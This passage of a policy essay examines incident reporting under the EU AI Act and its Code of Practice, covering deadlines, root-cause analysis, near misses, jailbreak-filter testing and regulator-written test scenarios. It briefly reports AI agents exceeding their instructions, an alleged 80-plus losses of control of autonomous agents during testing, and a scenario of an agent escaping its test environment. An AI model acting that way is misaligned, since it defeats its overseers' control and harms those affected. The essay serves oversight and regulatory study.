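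Under Commitment 9, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm. A signatory has two days if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

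act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the template the Commission has published for these reports. A template makes reports easier to compare, but a company could fill in every field without finding out why the incident happened. The root cause field deserves the closest reading. An answer such as "The agent exceeded its instructions" only restates the incident. A useful answer would explain which inputs led the agent to do so, which safeguard should have stopped it, and why that safeguard failed. The company can omit the root cause from its first report but must include it in the final one.

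OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, according to a Reuters report carried by Financial Express (*Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*). But the reports that companies later filed were incomplete, as Virkkunen complained in November. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

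The larger gap concerns near misses, which the Code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss can be grounds for updating a Model Report or reviewing the framework. But they have to report a near miss to the AI Office only if it is part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. If Hugging Face's defenses had held in July, OpenAI would have learned almost as much about its agents but might not have had to file a report.

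Near misses may also be much more common than serious incidents. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, and presumably most of those cases harmed nobody outside the company. A regulator that saw all of them could find out which safeguards failed most often.

A company with good monitoring will record more near misses than one with poor monitoring, and so will look worse. Under one of the Code's recitals, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that won't reassure a company that has seen a competitor's near-miss count appear in a lawsuit. Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing only industry-wide totals and asking each company what it changed after its most alarming near misses. They should question a company that reported none while running thousands of agents more closely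 than one that reported 50.

### Credit for better methods

A company that follows a rule closely may keep using a method after a better one exists. Recital (f) of the Code is meant to prevent this. Under the recital, if a company can demonstrate equal or better safety through a more efficient alternative, that alternative should count as advancing the state of the art and be considered for wider use.

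Suppose Linden wants to replace its filter for hacking requests. It tests the old and new filters on the same 10,000 attempted jailbreaks. The old one misses 60, and the new one misses 25 and uses half as much computing power. Linden couldn't have shown this without measuring what its safeguards do. But it chose the jailbreaks, and it might have chosen ones the new filter handles well. A fairer comparison would use attacks someone else wrote after Linden finished building the filter.

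The recital offers recognition but no specific reward, and a company might still keep a better method private so that officials don't come to expect it. The Code's security rules are firmer. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may depart from certain listed protections only if it adopts alternatives that achieve the same objectives, and it must justify them in its Model Report. The AI Office could read the recital similarly and accept a substitute for an old test only when the company shows what the new one detects.

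*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes giving companies much less choice. Regulators would define shared risk levels by listing tasks that a model at each level can do, and would set a fixed consequence for each level. A company that expected its model to reach the highest level before the next round of tests would have to stop developing it until adequate safeguards were in place.

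Under this approach, a company that ran the listed tests mechanically might learn little, but it would still have to act on the results. The question about learning leaves out this advantage. However, the list would become outdated. Ayobami tries to solve this by also counting unlisted tasks of similar difficulty or danger, which brings back the judgment that the list was supposed to replace. Even the listed tasks need some judgment. One is fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and Anthropic had to survey its own staff to decide whether Opus 4.6 could come close to that.

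Ayobami's comparison with bank regulation suggests a compromise. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed their own scenarios for testing whether they could survive a downturn. Afterwards, the US Federal Reserve wrote standard scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to estimate the losses. The AI Office could similarly write a few scenarios each year, such as an agent that finds a way out of its test environment, and require every signatory to show how its model and safeguards would perform. Signatories would still write their own scenarios for dangers the Office hadn't considered. The Office would have to change its scenarios often enough that signatories couldn't reuse the previous year's answers.
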